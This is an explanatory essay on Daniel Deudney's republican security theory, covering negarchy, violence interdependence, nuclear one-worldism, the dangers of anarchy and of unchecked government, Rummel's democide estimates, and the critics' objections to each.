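# Republican Security Theory and Federal-Republican Alternatives to World Government

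## The problem and the basic terms

Republican security theory is an account of how political communities can protect themselves from violence. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has developed it since the 1990s from older writing about republics, especially by Montesquieu and the Americans who drafted and defended the Constitution of 1787. He treats war between states and tyranny within them as two halves of one problem. People can be killed because no government has authority over their attackers, or because nobody can check the government that rules them.

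Nuclear weapons pose this problem in its most extreme form. No common authority stands above the states that own them, and ballistic missiles can reach any point on Earth in less than an hour. Fear of retaliation and voluntary agreements restrain these states, but they can let the agreements lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* (2026) notes that the two countries are without a bilateral nuclear arms control agreement for the first time in decades.

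The obvious remedy seems to be a world government strong enough to disarm everyone. Campbell Craig of Cardiff University recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once reasoned that total disarmament was not going to happen, that the bomb therefore made a world government necessary at once, and that the only way to get one was to wage war on the Soviet Union. Even a world government created peacefully could become a tyranny, and its subjects could not flee abroad or hope for a rival power to bring it down, as the subjects of an ordinary tyrant can. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, writes that the early advocates of a world state understood this danger well. They proposed many checks and balances but got no further, because none seemed strong enough to rely on.

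Deudney argues that political communities can avoid both dangers by binding one another, so that none is free to attack and none rules the others. He calls this arrangement negarchy. For nuclear weapons, it would mean a union whose members forbid anyone, including the union's own organs, to hold such weapons ready for use. The world's warheads would therefore not simply pass to a single guardian. Members would keep an explicit right to withdraw. The main dispute is whether such a union could hold together without a sovereign to enforce its rules. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts Deudney's proposal with the view of a rival school that only an authoritative world state would work.

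### Deudney and his works

Deudney came to the subject from policy work. He was a Senate aide on energy and the environment in the late 1970s and then a researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental think tank in Washington, which published his *Whole Earth Security* in 1983. The theory itself begins with his article *The Philadelphian system* (1995). He argued there that the American union between 1787 and 1861 was neither a state nor a system of independent states, and he proposed the term negarchy for what it was. In *Geopolitics as theory* (2000), Deudney added material conditions to the theory. He asked which political arrangements can protect people given a particular geography and weapons technology, and why an arrangement that works in one period may fail in the next.

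The main book, Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007), combines these two lines of work with a history of political thought from the Greek city-state to the present. "Going Critical", a 2019 article, returns to nuclear weapons and proposes a modified form of what Deudney calls nuclear one-worldism, the view that such weapons make the existing system of states unsafe. *Dark Skies* (2020) applies the same concerns to human expansion into space. The 2024 chapter briefly restates the nuclear argument and appears to be his latest published statement of the theory as of December 2026. His Global Governance Forum profile, *Daniel Deudney*, lists two further books, *Pax Atomica* and *Home Rules*, as works in progress.

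### Anarchy, hierarchy and republic

In the study of international relations, anarchy means the absence of a common authority over the actors, not chaos. India and Pakistan are in anarchy with each other because no court or government can compel either of them, yet every January they exchange lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement not to attack those sites.

Hierarchy is a condition in which one authority commands the others and they cannot effectively restrain it. In Stalin's Soviet Union, for example, no court, assembly or province could refuse the leadership. This is Deudney's usage, which is narrower than the common one. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the later twentieth century, applied "hierarchy" to any political system with a government on top, including both Denmark and Stalin's Soviet Union. Deudney applies it only where the governed cannot effectively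 restrain the government, which excludes Denmark.

In republican security theory, a republic is a polity with political liberty, popular sovereignty and limited government. Switzerland is a clear example. In a note to *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney says that the historian William Everdell comes close to his own definition when he describes republicanism as a "kaleidoscope of institutions" with the single purpose of preventing rule by one person. A country's official name therefore doesn't determine whether it is a republic. A "people's republic" that jails its opposition does not qualify. A constitutional monarchy such as Denmark comes close, because it has adopted most of the devices republics use to control power.

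### Sovereignty and the state

Sovereignty is the final right to decide within a political order. Politicians often use the word for other things, such as a country's freedom of action or its influence over its own fate, which causes much confusion. A government that signs a treaty limiting its missiles gives up some freedom of action, but it does not give anyone else the final right to decide how its country is governed.

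Political theorists have long disagreed about where sovereignty lies. Jean Bodin in the sixteenth century and Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth insisted that it should rest with the ruler or the state apparatus and that it cannot be divided. Republican writers placed it in the people, who lend limited powers to several bodies. The United States is the standard example, since neither the president nor Congress nor any single state holds final authority. Hannah Arendt went further and suggested that the greatest American innovation in politics may have been to abolish sovereignty within the republic.

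If Bodin and Hobbes were right, a union of states could only be either a bargain among sovereigns, which would leave them in anarchy, or a new sovereign above them. Deudney's third arrangement would be impossible.

The Weberian state is named after the German sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Modern France is an example, because its army and police answer to national authority and no region may raise its own forces. A Weberian world state would hold the same monopoly over the whole planet, or at least a monopoly on the weapons needed to make war. A Weberian state may be a republic or a despotism, because Weber's definition covers who holds force but not whether anyone can restrain the holder.

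### League, confederation, federation, unitary state

Political communities can join together more or less tightly. The usual names for the degrees of union are these:

| Form | Who has the last word | What the centre can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | Each member government | Host meetings, record promises, recommend action | League of Nations, 1920–1946 |
| Confederation | The members, who delegate certain powers | Direct the member governments, but seldom reach individuals | The American states under the Articles of Confederation, 1781–1789 |
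| Federation | A constitution that divides powers between two levels | Make and enforce law for individuals within its own field | Germany since 1949 |
| Unitary state | The central government | Govern everyone, and redraw or abolish lower levels | France |

Actual unions do not fit these categories well. The European Union makes laws that apply directly to individuals, as a federation does, but its members keep their own armies and may leave. German jurists made a simpler distinction between a *Staatenbund*, a union of states, and a *Bundesstaat*, a federal state. Deudney's term "states-union" comes from *Staatenbund*.

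Deudney calls his nuclear proposal "Republican-Federal" but specifies that the union should be confederal, not federal, meaning that members could withdraw. "Federal" in the label refers to a tradition of dividing and restraining power, not to a federation as the table defines it. "World government" is a similarly loose term. According to the publisher's summary, *Bounding Power* concludes that a "mutually restraining world government" is now necessary for security, whereas the 2024 chapter rejects anything resembling a "world statist government". The two positions are compatible if "government" can mean common rules and institutions with no single holder of force behind them. On that reading, Deudney's proposal is an alternative to a world state, but an alternative to world government only in a narrower sense.

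### Realism, liberalism and their common ancestor

Realism is one of the two schools that have dominated academic argument about international security. Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority that protects states from one another. They conclude that each state must rely on its own strength and its allies, whatever its ideals, and that peace lasts only while power is balanced or one state is strong enough to keep order. After the Cold War, many realists therefore expected NATO to weaken without the enemy that had held it together, and its members to drift back into rivalry.

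Liberals, in a sense that has little to do with party politics, think the record is less bleak. They argue that trade, shared institutions and representative government can make cooperation last. Deudney and his most frequent co-author, G. John Ikenberry of Princeton, defend this outlook in *Foreign Affairs* as a vision of nation-states cooperating for security and prosperity. The best-known liberal claim, called the democratic peace, is that liberal democracies seldom or never fight each other. Deudney accepts that extensive evidence supports it, but he points out in a note to *The Philadelphian system* that the United States repeatedly attacked Native American peoples who practised a good deal of participatory democracy.

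In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that realism and liberalism are fragments of an older republican theory, and that most of their main ideas came from republicans writing about republics. A small free city had to fear both conquest by its neighbours and its own generals, and the writers who worried about such cities thought about the two dangers together. Realists later kept the balance of power and the fear of anarchy but lost interest in what a state armed for survival may do to its own people, which is why Deudney considers the republican theory superior to theirs. Liberals kept the constitutional limits and the hope of peace among free peoples, but he thinks they paid too little attention to geography and weapons, which determine how much danger people are in to begin with.

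In his 2008 review of *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Takashi Inoguchi describes how Deudney rereads the classical authors as participants in a single long debate. Hobbes is so intent on escaping anarchy that he ends in absolutism, while Locke goes towards the other extreme, trying to widen freedom without losing law and order. The republican alternative is to mix different degrees of anarchy and hierarchy at different levels of political life.

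Inoguchi admires Deudney's reconstruction but doubts how widely it applies. He points out that republican ideas also appear in the political and intellectual histories of many non-Western countries, and that Deudney plays this down by building his template from one tradition. (Deudney also reinterprets the fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun, but including one such thinker does not change the selection much.) Inoguchi also questions whether republicanism should replace realism as the dominant theory. He would rather explain why rival pictures of world order persist side by side.

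This objection is stronger against the theory's intellectual history than against its security argument. Whether mutual restraint prevents war and tyranny does not depend on who thought of it first, so the security argument could survive even if the theory's account of its origins were wrong. There is also a practical problem, because a nuclear union would have to include China, India and Pakistan, and an argument that draws almost entirely on European and American precedents gives their leaders little reason to see the project as theirs.

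### Reception and admitted limits

In a 2007 review, Charles Kupchan called *Bounding Power* one of the most important works of international relations theory in recent years. The book shared the American Political Science Association's Jervis-Schroeder prize in 2008 and the International Studies Association's Book of the Decade award for 2000–2009. Some of the praise deserves less weight, because Ikenberry, who called the book "truly brilliant" in *Foreign Affairs*, is the co-author mentioned above, and the extracts on the publisher's page are meant to sell copies. The judgments of two professional associations and a range of independent reviewers deserve more, though prizes reward originality and learning, and a book can have both and still be wrong about what would keep people safe.

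Inoguchi raised the most practical complaint, which is that Deudney does not make clear how the world would reach the order he proposes, including how nuclear states could be persuaded to give up their weapons and which would go first. If the transition required a great deal of violence, or a dominant power imposing its will, it would produce what the theory sets out to avoid.

Deudney admits several limits in *Bounding Power*. The book relies on Western sources, centres on the United States and deals almost only with violence. In 2000 he had already defined simple security as "the absence of violence applied to bodies", which excludes deaths from poverty and disease. He also concedes that the book does not test its claims systematically, which is probably the most serious of these limits. His 2000 article offered hypotheses about which arrangements work under which material conditions and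 ended with an agenda for further research. Nearly 25 years later, he described the aim of his nuclear chapter as summarising a school of thought, and left it to a larger future effort to show that the school's ideas are superior.

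## Violence interdependence and the limits of anarchy

Violence interdependence is the degree to which actors can do one another serious violent harm. It depends on geography (how far apart the actors are and what lies between them) and technology (what they can send across the gap). Deudney's case against anarchy depends on this variable because he does not consider anarchy equally dangerous everywhere. For example, two peoples separated by an ocean that neither can cross are safe from each other even though they are in anarchy.

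In the interview *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney ranks violence interdependence in four degrees: absent, weak, strong and intense. He gives no figures for them there, but historical cases illustrate the range. Violence interdependence was absent between Castile and the Mexica in 1400, because they had no means of reaching each other. It was weak between Britain and the United States in 1814, when British troops burned the public buildings of Washington but left after about a day and could not have held the country. It was strong between France and the Habsburgs in the seventeenth century, when either could take a province from the other in a few seasons of campaigning. It was intense between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1980, when each could have killed a large part of the other's population in an afternoon.

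Deudney places the important threshold between strong and intense violence interdependence. Anarchy among individuals, which government ends, is the first anarchy, and anarchy among governments is the second. He considers the first intolerable because individuals live within easy reach of one another. In *Bounding Power*, he therefore describes a first anarchy as any anarchy with intense violence interdependence, and calls it "incompatible with security". The second anarchy is often violent, but governments can survive in it as long as they cannot destroy one another quickly. If weapons improve until they can, the second anarchy becomes as dangerous as the first.

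### Trade, conquest and relative power

Economic interdependence measures what actors would lose if they stopped dealing with each other, and it can be high where violence interdependence is low, or the reverse. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two countries were at war a year later. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little but could annihilate each other. Deudney complained to Theory Talks that realists write about violence and liberals about interdependence, but hardly anyone writes about the two together.

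The balance between attack and defence is a separate factor, which concerns how hard it is to take territory compared with holding it. On the Western Front between 1914 and 1918, the defence was so strong that the lines moved only a few kilometres for most of the war, while millions of men died. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, observes that actors now find it ever easier to destroy one another but much harder to conquer one another. This complicates his theory, because large states usually formed in the past when one group became strong enough to subdue its neighbours. He argues that nuclear weapons make leaving anarchy more urgent but also block conquest, the way people used to leave it.

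The main variable in most realist theories is the distribution of power, or who is stronger than whom. North Korea has a smaller economy than Vermont, yet its missiles can probably reach American cities, so it is close to the United States in its ability to do harm despite being far less powerful. The word "interdependence" implies that each side is exposed to violence from the other. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns killed some 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 of its own men. Exposure this one-sided tends to end in conquest, and therefore in hierarchy.

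### The argument in four premises

Deudney's argument about anarchy runs as follows:

1. Geography and technology determine how much harm actors can do one another, and how fast.
2. Where they can do a great deal of harm quickly, anarchy is incompatible with security.
3. Technological change brings ever larger spaces into this condition.
4. The space that needs common restraint therefore grows.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which follows from a more general idea summarised in Inoguchi's review of *Bounding Power*. People are secure when something restrains violence. The restraint may come from the material context, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, or people may have to construct it. A community behind a mountain range does not need an agreement with the people on the other side. Once those people have aircraft, the mountains no longer protect it,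 and only a political restraint can take their place.

The conclusion establishes a need for common restraint but not for a common state, and it does not imply that the need will be met. In the 2016 interview, Deudney said that the world should expect either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy, and he was not confident that the exit would happen.

### From the village to the missile

The distances and times below are approximate. They show how much warning people had, or have, in five settings.

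| Setting | Possible enemies | Distance | Time for a serious attack to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A village without government | Neighbouring households | 100 metres | One minute |
| Tuscany around 1260 | Florence and Siena | 50 km | Three or four days |
| Europe around 1650 | Paris and Vienna | 1,000 km | Seven weeks or more |
| Europe in 1914 | Berlin and Paris | 880 km | Five weeks, including mobilisation |
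| The missile age | Moscow and Washington | 7,800 km | Half an hour |

In a village without authority, strength gives little protection. Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, and everyone has to sleep. A family that waits to find out whether its neighbours are hostile may find out too late, so even peaceful families have a reason to strike first. Hobbes also noticed that kings live in the same anarchy towards each other without causing the same misery, because each king protects his subjects' work. Deudney thinks that early arguments about a state of nature always depended on material facts of this kind, even when they left those facts unstated.

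Medieval Italian cities faced the same problem as the village, with rival families fighting each other from fortified towers inside the walls. Many cities hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern and judge them for a limited term. Cities could not destroy each other as quickly. Siena routed the Florentine army at Montaperti in 1260, but Florence survived. Florence and its imperial allies finally took Siena in 1555, after a siege of more than a year. By then both cities faced a larger danger. The French army that entered Italy in 1494 brought mobile siege guns that could breach old walls in hours, and France and Spain fought for decades over the Italian states, which never formed a lasting union. This is perhaps the best historical illustration of the third and fourth premises, and it also shows that people may fail to build a larger union even when they need one.

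Early modern Europe is Deudney's main example of an anarchy restrained by nature. The Alps, the Pyrenees and the Channel divided it, and ox-drawn transport and bad roads slowed armies. Spanish troops usually took about seven weeks to march the roughly 1,000 kilometres from Milan to the Low Countries, even though they crossed friendly territory with food waiting for them. An invader had to live off hostile country and stop for winter, which gave the victim time to raise troops and find allies. A would-be conqueror of the whole continent ran out of money or men while its opponents could still find allies. No one unified Europe, and most of the larger states survived.

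Railways and steamships changed this in the nineteenth century. In August 1914 Germany moved some three million men by train in about two weeks. Soldiers still walked beyond the last station, so the time from Berlin to the outskirts of Paris fell less than one might expect. The number of men who arrived and the power of their guns changed more. Distance had also ceased to protect other continents. In the summer of 1900 Germany shipped an expeditionary corps some 20,000 kilometres to China, where the first units landed within about two months. In a review first published in 2007, John J. Reilly (2020, *The Long View*) describes Deudney as arguing that the industrial system threatened to make the anarchy among states intolerable for the first time since Europeans had learned to balance power.

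A missile from Russia reaches Washington in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast arrives sooner. A person can walk two or three kilometres in half an hour, so in terms of warning time, Moscow and Washington are now as close as neighbouring villages. Reilly points out that the delivery systems are more intolerable than the bombs. A warhead that had to cross the Atlantic by ship would be just as destructive, but governments would have days to find it, negotiate or evacuate a port.

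### Historical security materialism

In a 2000 article, Deudney turned this reasoning into a general theory, which he called historical security materialism. He argued that changes in the material context change which political arrangements can provide security. He openly modelled the theory on Marx's, in which a society's tools and skills, its forces of production, support a certain system of property and labour, and law and politics rest on that system. As the forces of production develop, they outgrow the system, which becomes an obstacle and eventually breaks down.

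Deudney adapts Marx by replacing forces of production with "forces of destruction" and modes of production with "modes of protection". The forces of destruction consist of geography and technology, and they vary in volume (how much violence is available) and velocity (how fast it arrives). Modes of protection are the regular practices communities use to try to keep themselves safe. The real-state mode concentrates, mobilises and uses armed force, as Prussia did in the eighteenth century. The federal-republican mode ties the parties into shared institutions and keeps their forces small and slow to act. Deudney hypothesises that the real-state mode works where violence is scarce and slow but fails where it is plentiful and fast, and that the reverse holds for the federal-republican mode. He uses the forces of destruction to distinguish the early modern, global-industrial and planetary-nuclear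 periods.

Deudney also borrows some of Marx's critical vocabulary. For Deudney, a contradiction is a mismatch between old practices and new weapons, and reification is the habit of treating something people made, such as the sovereign state, as a fact of nature. But Marx thought that capitalism produced a class with both the motive and the numbers to overthrow it, and Deudney identifies no equivalent class. Everyone has an interest in surviving, but the officials who run the existing system also have an interest in keeping it, and nobody has a special interest in replacing it.

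The hypothesis also fits poorly with Deudney's favourite example, the American union of 1787. The union was federal-republican and lasted for more than seventy years, mostly at a time when violence was scarce and slow by later standards. By the simple version of the rule, it should have been bad at providing security. One possible explanation is that America's location made up the difference. An article on the international relations website E-IR quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that in America "nature itself works for the people", on a boundless continent far from Europe's quarrels. This explanation is plausible, but it adds to the rule the condition that a community with good enough natural barriers can survive under arrangements that would have ruined it elsewhere.

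Deudney acknowledges several predecessors, including Montesquieu and the novelist H. G. Wells. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that the great plains of Asia favoured large despotic empires, while Europe's natural divisions produced states of moderate size in which people could live under laws. Deudney took from him the idea that liberty depends partly on terrain, and from Wells an attention to technology. In *Anticipations* (1901), Wells reasoned that a city of walkers could not extend much more than four miles from its centre, that horses doubled this distance, and that railways would multiply it again. He expected faster transport to make political boundaries drawn for the age of horses obsolete too. Deudney says that before Wells, thinking about material conditions mostly concerned geography, and that people who try to foresee how nanotechnology, space colonies or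 artificial intelligence will affect humans still follow his example. He does not treat Wells as a reliable prophet, since Wells trusted central planning and overlooked the environmental damage caused by industry.

The American philosopher John Dewey provided the link from technology to politics. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which Deudney told Theory Talks he considers the most important book of twentieth-century political thought, Dewey defined a public as everyone affected by the consequences of an activity, including people who take no part in it. Industry created publics that no existing government matched, such as everyone downstream of a factory. Deudney similarly argues that if a war between two countries could kill people in a hundred others, the people of all those countries belong to one public, which does not yet have a corresponding institution.

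In *Turbo Change*, Deudney (2018) restated the programme as the study of fit and misfit between material forces and institutions, and extended it from violence to the environment and information. He also stopped comparing the world to a village, as he had in the subtitle of his main book, *From the Polis to the Global Village*. He now thought it was more like a mat of debris drifting down a narrowing river with no way back. This image is gloomier and more consistent with the theory, since a village already has some of the institutions that the world lacks.

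*Rethinking Geopolitics* (2023) raises a more basic objection to Deudney's whole approach, which merges geography with technology. It blames much of the confusion about geopolitics on too broad an idea of geography, and urges scholars to put geography itself back at the centre. Deudney has a good reason for merging the two, because the Channel has been 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest throughout recorded history and has protected England very differently against rowing boats, bombers and missiles. But governments pay for weapons and choose which to build, as they do not with mountains, so part of what he treats as a cause of political arrangements is also a product of them. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, created much of the violence interdependence that later endangered them.

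### Measuring it without looking at the outcome

Analysts can estimate the intensity of violence interdependence without waiting for a war. This matters because the second premise would be true by definition if a catastrophic war were the only evidence that interdependence was intense. A reasonable measure would be the share of a population that a rival could kill within a given time. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1979 that a large Soviet attack could kill between 35 and 77 per cent of Americans. Any estimate for Britain in 1814 would have been indistinguishable from zero.

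The threshold at which anarchy becomes intolerable is harder to define. Historians estimate that the Holy Roman Empire lost between 15 per cent and more than a third of its population in the Thirty Years' War. Germany's military deaths in the First World War were about 3 per cent of its population. If early modern Europe was a tolerable anarchy and industrial Europe was close to an intolerable one, the share of the population that died cannot be what separates them. Deudney's emphasis on the velocity of violence partly answers this objection, since the earlier deaths were spread over thirty years and came mostly from hunger and disease. But some people starved because soldiers had taken their grain, and a definition of security that leaves out such deaths makes the older system look safer than it was.

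"Tolerable" seems to mean that the political units survive, which is a fair standard for states but a poor one for people. Even by that standard Poland is a problem, since its neighbours divided it up completely between 1772 and 1795, when armies still moved on foot. The scale of violence interdependence works well at its extremes, but in the middle, where most historical cases fall, it is too easy to assign the degree after seeing the outcome.

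### Exposed neighbours at peace

Some neighbouring states could do each other great harm, yet they live without a common government and do not fear each other. London is within reach of French nuclear missiles, but no British government plans for a French attack. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, and the two countries have been at peace ever since. In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called such groups of states pluralistic security communities, whose members keep separate governments but confidently expect to settle disputes without war. They found these communities easier to establish and preserve than full mergers. Nuclear deterrence is the better-known counterexample, and many realists credit it with the absence of war between the great powers since 1945.

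Deudney can reply that these relationships are not plain anarchies. When Norway and Sweden separated, they agreed to create a neutral zone along the border and dismantle fortresses there. The United States and Britain limited their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, long before anyone thought of the Canadian border as naturally peaceful. Deudney recommends mutual restraints of this kind, and these did help. But if every peaceful pair of neighbours turns out to have had enough restraint, and every warring pair too little, no case could count against the second premise.

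A better defence is to argue only that exposure to violence makes security depend on goodwill, and to drop the claim that it always produces insecurity. Britain and France are safe from each other while their relations are good, but nothing in the material context would protect them if relations became bad. Castile and the Mexica in 1400, by contrast, were safe whatever they might have thought of each other. This weaker claim still supports a search for durable restraints, but it does not show that anarchy and security cannot coexist.

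### Determinism, culture and ideas

Deudney described the geopolitical writing of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as deterministic and crude, and critics have brought a similar charge against him. Reilly objects that terrain does not predict the form of government. The islands and isolated valleys of East Asia produced nothing like the republics of Greece, and the Andes, which are at least as broken up, held one of history's most centralised empires by the sixteenth century. Small republics existed in North America before Columbus, although the continent's geography supposedly invites unification. Reilly also does not find it obvious from a map that China should have become one state and Europe many.

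Later research supports Deudney on that last point. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde et al., 2023) simulated the growth of states on a detailed map of Eurasia and found that either topography or the location of good farmland alone was enough to produce many states in Europe and a unified China. The model did not match the history of the Americas as closely, so Reilly's Andean example still stands. Deudney could reply that the Incas used technology to overcome their mountains, with at least 30,000 kilometres of roads and teams of relay runners, though they built much of that network because they had an empire to run.

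His more general defence is that he is explaining which arrangements work, not which ones people adopt. An engineer who says that a bridge of a certain design will fall in a high wind does not predict that nobody will build it. This is a fair answer to the charge of determinism, but it means that the theory can't explain history on its own. Inefficient arrangements might disappear because the states that have them lose wars, as the Italian cities did, or because people learn from near misses. The first process is useless with nuclear weapons, since the lesson might come too late for anyone to apply it.

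Culture and ideas are a more serious difficulty. The political scientist Alexander Wendt remarked that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. The size of the arsenals would suggest the opposite, so something else must account for the difference. Alexander Hamilton, one of Deudney's own republican authorities, traced many wars in *Federalist* No. 6 to the ambitions and resentments of leaders and crowds. Reilly adds that constitutional procedures work only if the people who operate them are reasonably honest and public-spirited, and that many failed states have had splendid constitutions.

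Deudney can accept most of this about the causes of particular wars. He is concerned with how much damage an ambitious leader or an angry crowd can do, and resentment between two countries is less dangerous when neither can reach the other. Reilly's point about constitutions is harder to reconcile with his theory. Deudney argues that people need common restraints in certain spaces, and that the whole Earth is now one of them. If such restraints require habits of trust that grow slowly and in particular places, the need for restraints may spread much faster than the ability to make them work.

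## Anarchy and hierarchy as two threats to security

Deudney's second argument starts from the fact that a government strong enough to stop its subjects from killing one another is also strong enough to kill them. He thinks anarchy is dangerous because nothing in it reliably restrains violence, and that a ruler whom nobody can check is just as unrestrained. He therefore calls the two extremes "fundamentally alike" and writes that governments can pose "as severe a security threat as first anarchy". This means people have to escape both at once, inside their own country and in its relations with others.

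### Hobbes's remedy and its cost

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes set out to end the first anarchy, the one among individuals. He traced their quarrels to competition, distrust and the desire for reputation, and argued that promises to keep the peace are worthless unless someone can punish those who break them. His remedy was an agreement among all individuals, in which each gives up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly on condition that all the others do the same. This sovereign can then use their combined strength to frighten them into peace.

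Hobbes's sovereign is not a party to this agreement, so he cannot breach it, and his subjects may not depose or punish him. He decides what their defence requires, raises taxes and armies for it, and controls which doctrines they may publish. Hobbes lets a condemned man fight for his life, since nobody can give up that right, but forbids anyone else to help him, even if he is innocent.

The second anarchy, among governments, remains because Hobbes proposed no sovereign over kings. People who once feared their neighbours must now fear foreign armies and their own ruler instead. John Locke thought this a bad exchange. In his *Second Treatise* of 1689, he argued that it is worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 than of 100,000 separate men, because the commander's intentions are no better than theirs and his force is 100,000 times greater.

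### How many people governments have killed

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel made the largest attempt to count the victims of governments. He coined the word democide for the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government, including genocide, executions, deliberate famine, the indiscriminate bombing of cities and the deaths of forced labourers whose masters did not care whether they lived. The term excludes soldiers who die in battle. In his summary chapter, *20th Century Democide*, Rummel put the total at almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, compared with about 38.5 million battle deaths in all the international and civil wars of the period. Fifteen regimes killed some 151 million of the victims.

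Rummel (1994), in *Death by Government*, explains how he reached these figures. He collected almost 8,200 estimates from more than a thousand sources, including openly partisan ones, because he wanted the lowest and highest numbers that anyone had published. For each regime he added up the lowest estimates for executions, camp deaths and so on, then did the same with the highest, and assumed that the truth lay somewhere between the two sums. Within that range he chose a middle value, guided by specialists on the country. The ranges are enormous:

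| Regime | Lowest estimate (millions) | Rummel's choice (millions) | Highest estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1917–1987 | 28 | 62 | 127 |
| Communist China, 1949–1987 | 6 | 35 | 103 |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia, 1975–1979 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |

Rummel called his numbers rough approximations and said he would be amazed if later research came within 10 per cent of his figure for Cambodia. He later raised the world total to 262 million, adding 50 million from a new estimate for the European colonies and 38 million from the famine under Mao, which he had come to regard as intentional. Deudney could not simply adopt the larger total, because his definition of security covers violence to bodies, and the famine's victims died of starvation rather than violence.

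Other scholars have disputed both the sources and the arithmetic. The genocide researcher Barbara Harff complained in 1996 that Rummel nearly always leaned towards the highest guesses, though in 2017 she was more sympathetic and praised the scale of his work. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Dulić checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia against demographic research and found them much too high, with many based on hearsay from highly biased authors. He also attacked the assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, which is doubtful when the high figures are so far from the low ones. Rummel replied that critics ought to produce their own numbers. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić answered that this avoided the main issue, the quality of the sources. Dulić was right, because a lack of better evidence does not make hearsay reliable.

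Gleditsch (2017), in *Rudy Rummel*, credits Rummel with publishing all his sources and calculations, which let critics check them. Gleditsch also reports a reviewer's complaint that Rummel used no Russian-language sources for the Soviet Union. That omission probably mattered a lot. Rummel attributed almost 40 million deaths to the Soviet labour camps, whereas the records that became available around the end of the Soviet Union list about 1.6 million deaths in the camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953. Historians think the records are incomplete, but few would now defend a figure close to Rummel's.

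Still, even if Rummel's original total were four times too high, it would exceed his count of battle deaths. The bigger problem is that he counted deaths from starvation and overwork when he held a government responsible for them, but counted only battle deaths for war. Lacina and Gleditsch (2005), in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, distinguish combatant deaths, battle deaths and war deaths, the broadest category, which includes people who die of the hunger and disease that a war causes. In Congo after 1998, such people far outnumbered those who died in the fighting.

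It is also unclear which deaths to attribute to hierarchy. Rummel included the Chinese warlords of 1917 to 1949 among his killer governments, although a country divided among rival warlords is closer to anarchy. The Holocaust is a more important example. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, fewer than 200,000 of them from Germany. Most of the others lived in countries that Germany had invaded or was allied with. They died because no one inside Germany could restrain Hitler and no one outside stopped him in time.

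Rummel's work therefore supports a weaker claim than the one he made. Governments killed tens of millions of unarmed people in the twentieth century, which puts unchecked rule on the same scale as war, but his figures cannot establish which was worse.

### How war and tyranny feed each other

Rummel found that most democide happened during or soon after a war or revolution. War lets rulers use force in the name of necessity and treat part of the population as the enemy. War has this effect on democracies too, though much less. Rummel attributed about 1 per cent of democide to democracies, nearly all of it against foreigners in wartime, and noted that their governments usually hid it. British ministers, for example, told the House of Commons that their bombers were attacking military targets in Germany when the policy was to destroy workers' homes.

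Preparing for war can also change who governs. In 1653 the estates of Brandenburg, an assembly dominated by nobles, granted their ruler, Frederick William, six years of funding for a standing army. A war in the Baltic began two years later, and he kept collecting taxes without the estates' consent and never called a full assembly again. Republican writers more often took this lesson from Rome, where generals marched their armies on the city. States can resist this pressure, however. Britain postponed elections and detained people without trial during the Second World War, but voters removed the wartime prime minister, Winston Churchill, in July 1945, soon after victory in Europe.

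Hierarchy within a state can also make war between states more likely. No Iraqi court or parliament could stop Saddam Hussein when he invaded Iran in 1980 or Kuwait in 1990. In 1988, near the end of the war with Iran, his forces killed at least 50,000 Kurds in northern Iraq. Rummel's explanation is that a dictator has fewer people to persuade than a leader in a free society, where parties, churches, unions and newspapers pull in different directions and a leader can rarely unite enough of them behind a war or a massacre.

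It is less certain how far despotic states are more warlike in general. Rummel found no war between stable democracies since 1816, but he acknowledged that other researchers saw hardly any correlation between a country's type of government and the number of wars it fought. He objected that they gave the American invasion of Grenada the same weight as a world war, and that they should have measured severity. The objection is reasonable, but he measures severity by the number of its own people a country loses, and a rich democracy with a modern air force can kill many foreigners while losing few soldiers.

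A republic with a dangerous neighbour has to arm, whether or not despotism made the neighbour dangerous, and its government then acquires soldiers, secrets and emergency powers that it could use at home. This is Deudney's best reason for treating anarchy and hierarchy together. A constitution that protects citizens from their rulers may not survive long in a violent anarchy, and unchecked rulers make the anarchy more violent.

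### Quiet autocracies, civil wars and a world state

Many autocracies kill few of their subjects. Harff cites Uzbekistan and Saudi Arabia, one of the most authoritarian countries in the world, where state executions number only in the hundreds. She concludes that unchecked power permits mass killing but does not cause it. Causes include an ideology that excludes part of the population and the fears of a ruling ethnic minority. In democratic Sri Lanka, by contrast, the government's military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel movement in 1989 and 1990.

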